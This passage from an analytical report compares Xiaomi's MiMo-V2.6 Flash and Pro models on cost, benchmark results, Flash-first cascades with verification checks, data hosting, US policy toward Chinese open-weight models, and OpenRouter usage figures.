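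ModelIndex.ai's listing covers speed and uptime but not accuracy, so a customer who suspects that a host is less accurate has to test it. About 180 attempts at each of two hosts would probably reveal a ten-point difference in success rate. At the worked session's cost, that is $13 of tokens per host. Detecting a difference as small as the 2.2 points between the two checkpoints would take about 3,700 attempts at each host, or roughly $260 each.

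## Intended uses and the choice between Flash and Pro

Xiaomi markets its three hosted V2.6 models for different kinds of work. According to 新智元, Flash is for office work with frequent requests and many tasks. Pro is for complex projects, long tasks and high-value work, including cybersecurity and scientific research. Pro-UltraSpeed is for live interaction and other work that needs fast answers. Franzen likewise describes Flash as a model for high-volume production work.

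These categories overlap because a company can have a high volume of complex tasks. For example, a company with 50,000 difficult tasks a day fits the descriptions of both Flash and Pro.

Sources differ on UltraSpeed's speed and price. 新智元 reports up to ten times Pro's speed for three times the price, normally 500 tokens a second with a peak of 1,000. Dotson (2026), in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, reports up to 20 times the speed for ten times the price, and Xiaomi's price list confirms the higher price. 新智元 may have repeated the terms of an earlier trial. Xiaomi's *Notice on the Extension of the Limited-Time Experience of MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* also advertises 1,000 tokens a second, and reports that by 23 June Xiaomi had received more than 66,000 applications to use that version.

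UltraSpeed offers Pro's quality with less waiting. Someone who needs speed but can accept Flash's quality can use Cohere, which serves Flash at about a third of UltraSpeed's normal speed for about a thirtieth of the price per output token.

### Five jobs

The final results in *MiMo-V2.6* bear on three of the five jobs below.

| Job | Closest test | Flash | Pro | Model the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
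| Extracting data from many documents | None | – | – | Unknown |
| Routine coding | MiMo Code Bench | 61.2 | 63.2 | Flash, for its price |
| Operating desktop software | OSWorld-Verified | 80.8 | 82.0 | Flash, for its price |
| Long terminal tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 28.8 | 34.9 | Pro |
| Understanding audio or video | None | – | – | Unknown |

**Extracting data** is a typical high-volume job, such as reading thousands of invoices and returning the supplier, date and total from each. Flash does almost as well as Pro on JobBench and AutomationBench, but those benchmarks test whole office workflows and don't measure how often a model misreads a figure.

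Flash's saving per document is also small compared with the cost of a mistake. Suppose a company has 10,000 documents of 5,000 tokens each, and the model writes 500 tokens per document. At Xiaomi's batch prices, the job costs about $4 with Flash and $13 with Pro. If each mistake costs $1 to correct, Pro makes up the $9 difference by preventing nine mistakes. High volume alone is therefore a weak reason to choose Flash. A company can compare the models on documents with known answers, but it needs a large sample. A model would have to process about 3,000 documents without a mistake to give good evidence that its error rate is below one in 1,000.

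**Routine coding** includes tasks like adding a field to a form or updating a library. These are probably easier than the long tasks in DeepSWE, where Pro leads by four points, so Pro has less room to outperform Flash. Many projects also have automatic tests that catch failed attempts with little effort. Flash is a sensible default for this work, although a developer should still check for unnecessary changes that the tests would miss.

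**Operating desktop software** requires the model to read an instruction and a screenshot, then decide where to click or what to type. Dotson points out that one model, V2.6, can do all of this. At full resolution, a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes about 2,000 positions in the context window, so 100 screenshots fill about a fifth of it. Flash's lower price for new input reduces the cost of processing them, and its success rate is only 1.2 points below Pro's. But both models fail nearly a fifth of the time, which is too often for unsupervised work that includes payments or permanent deletions.

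Results on **long terminal tasks** best support Xiaomi's division of labour between Flash and Pro. Pro succeeds about a fifth more often than Flash, though it still fails almost two-thirds of the time. If both models used the same number of tokens, Flash would solve more tasks per dollar. Pro is the better choice when a company needs a particular task done, such as repairing a specific server, and can't move on to an easier one.

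Neither model has a published score for **understanding audio or video**. Dotson suggests giving the model a mixture of call recordings, screenshots, logs and notes, without first transcribing the calls with a separate tool. Pro is larger but may not do this better, because the two models' encoders are the same size and Flash had seven times as much mixed-media pre-training. A user could test both models by asking about recordings whose contents are known, then repeating the questions with accurate transcripts. If a model's answers improve, it probably misheard the recordings.

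### Letting Flash try first

A company can also use both models, with Flash attempting every task and Pro taking over when a check fails. Suppose a Flash attempt costs 1 unit and a Pro attempt costs 3.1, the ratio of Xiaomi's prices for new input and output. If Flash succeeds 68% of the time, roughly its DeepSWE score, Pro has to attempt the other 32%:

average cost = 1 + 0.32 × 3.1 = 1.99

The average is about 2.0 units per task, or 36% less than sending every task to Pro.

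This arrangement saves money only if Flash succeeds more than 1 ÷ 3.1, or 32%, of the time. On tasks like those in Terminal-Bench 4.0, Flash succeeds less often than that, and the average cost would be 3.2 units, slightly more than starting with Pro.

| Arrangement | Average cost per task | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 1.0 | 68 |
| Pro alone | 3.1 | 72 |
| Flash first, then Pro | 2.0 | About 72 to 91 |

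The range in the last row depends on how many of the tasks that Flash fails Pro can solve. If Pro solves everything Flash does plus four more, the pair solves 72. If the two models fail independently, Pro solves 23 of Flash's 32 failures and the pair solves 91. The true number is probably well below 91, because a task that is hard for Flash is usually hard for Pro too. If the pair solves only 72, the company spends about 25 units for each extra task that Pro solves, so it might prefer to use Flash alone and give the failed tasks to a person.

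The calculation assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. If Flash needs more than about 2.1 times as many tokens as Pro, the saving disappears. Caching also reduces the saving. Pro cost 2.7 times as much as Flash in the earlier worked session, and that ratio would reduce the saving to 31%. The ratio differs at other hosts. Based on the lowest prices in ModelIndex.ai's *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed*, Pro costs about six times as much as Flash for new input and four times as much for output.

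Pro also can't reuse Flash's KV cache, because the two models have different layers. If Pro continues Flash's unfinished work, its first request includes the whole history at the full input price. Starting again from the original files avoids this cost and any damage Flash did to them, but it discards any useful progress.

### What a poor check does

The calculation also assumes that the check is free and always right. If a person checks each of Flash's attempts, their time soon costs more than the tokens. In the worked session, Flash costs 7 cents and Pro costs 19 cents. Trying Flash first stops being cheaper than using Pro alone, without checking its work, once a check costs about 6 cents. At $60 an hour, that is less than four seconds of work.

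An unreliable check can accept bad work or reject good work. The table covers 100 hypothetical tasks, of which Flash gets 68 right and 32 wrong.

| Check on Flash's work | Tasks sent to Pro | Wrong results accepted | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 32 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Misses half of the failures | 16 | 16 | 1.50 |
| Rejects a quarter of the successes | 49 | 0 | 2.52 |
| Has both faults | 33 | 16 | 2.02 |

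A check that misses failures makes the system look cheaper, because fewer tasks reach Pro. If the check also rejects correct work, the cost is almost the same as with a perfect check, but the company accepts 16 wrong results and pays for Pro to redo 17 correct ones. The company can't detect this from the bill alone, so someone has to review a random sample of both accepted and rejected work.

How well the result can be checked matters as much as how difficult the task is. Tests work fairly well for code if they cover the behaviour that matters. For invoices, a program can check that the items add up to the total, but it can't easily detect that the model copied the wrong supplier's name. After a desktop task, a program can check whether the new order appears in the database, but it can't recall an email that Flash sent to the wrong customer. Trying Flash first is therefore safest when an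 attempt has no effect until it passes the check.

### Where the data goes

A request to Xiaomi's service can contain source code, customer records or images of an employee's screen. Franzen notes that using the service is harder for organisations with restrictions on servers based in China. Flash's weights are open, so these organisations can buy access from another host or run the model themselves.

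ModelIndex.ai lists seven hosts besides Xiaomi, including the Canadian company Cohere. A host's nationality doesn't determine where its servers are or how long it keeps requests, so a customer with strict data rules has to check both. Anyone buying through OpenRouter also needs to restrict requests to approved hosts, because Xiaomi is one of the hosts there.

A company that runs Flash privately keeps control of its data. vLLM has set-up recipes for both models. At 4-bit precision, Flash needs at least two H200 GPUs. The downloadable version may predate MOPD2, so a company should test the files it will use rather than rely only on Xiaomi's final scores.

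Running both models on private hardware is much harder to justify. vLLM estimates that together they need 888 GB of memory, which fits on a server with eight H200s but leaves less room for long conversations. The GPUs cost the same whether or not they are busy, so the calculation based on token prices no longer applies. If only a third of the tasks go to Pro, its share of the hardware may be idle for much of the day. A company could instead run Flash itself and buy Pro from an approved host, if its rules allow the difficult tasks to leave its network.

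### Moving from V2.5

Xiaomi's redirect in October let V2.5 customers switch to Flash without changing their programs, but Flash won't necessarily give the same answers. Customers should repeat their own tests, set an explicit limit on answer length and use the new model's name in their requests.

Xiaomi automatically redirected V2.5-Pro customers to the larger V2.6-Pro, but those who were satisfied with V2.5-Pro have reason to try Flash first. Flash scores higher than V2.5-Pro on all 14 tests for which Xiaomi gives both results, and costs about a third as much per token. Those tests cover agent work and security, so the case for Flash is less certain for factual questions and long documents.

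### US policy on Chinese models

Running Flash on American servers may not satisfy every American customer. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs found that start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

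The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

These recommendations are not law. If they led to a ban, a contractor probably couldn't comply by moving Flash to its own servers, because the recommendations concern the model's origin. A company that hopes to win federal contracts has reason to keep its instructions, tools and tests compatible with other models so that it can replace Flash more easily.

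### Evidence of use

According to Dotson, Xiaomi's model cards list V2.6 as available in Xiaomi's AI Studio, MiMo Desktop and MiMo Code. Xiaomi doesn't appear to have published usage figures for Flash in any of them. By early December 2026, no named company appeared to have published a detailed account of using Flash.

In the most detailed example of V2.6 at work, reported by 新智元, Xiaomi's materials team used Pro to design a porous material that captures PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants, from water. Pro reviewed papers and patents, proposed designs, set up simulations and selected candidates. The work took two to three days instead of a month. In simulations, not laboratory tests, two of the designs absorbed the pollutants at least a million times as well as a reference material. The example fits Xiaomi's description of Pro's role, though nobody reports giving Flash the same task.

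The best usage figures for Flash come from OpenRouter. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜|“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十* reports that Flash processed 4.23 trillion tokens there in the week to 15 November, about 2% of the service's total. Flash ranked eighth, up from outside the top 20 the week before. The leading model, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, processed 14 times as many tokens.

Flash's predecessor, V2.5, had been more popular. *小米MiMo-V2.5登顶OpenRouter全球双榜* (钟, 2026) reports that V2.5 led OpenRouter in late July with 10.46 trillion tokens a week, up from 1.46 trillion in May. Xiaomi's price cut at the end of May may explain part of that growth. Flash's total in mid-November was 40% of V2.5's July figure, even though Flash was the designated replacement.

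The ranking is uncertain because published counts differ. DoNews reports that OpenRouter's total for the week to 15 November was 211 trillion tokens, with a Tencent model in second place. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports 210 trillion for the following week, up 8.2%, which implies only about 194 trillion the week before. It also lists DeepSeek models in first and second place for five weeks in a row. The two outlets may be counting different things, but both report heavy use of Chinese models.

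Token counts also overstate how much work a model does, because agents resend their history with every request. If all of Flash's use resembled the worked session, the week's 4.23 trillion tokens would amount to about 700,000 sessions. Customers would have paid about $50,000 for them at Xiaomi's prices, or nearly $600,000 without caching. The count also leaves out requests sent to private copies or directly to Xiaomi. ModelIndex.ai shows 44,900 downloads of Flash from Hugging Face, but one user or automated system can download the files many times, and a single copy can serve a whole company.
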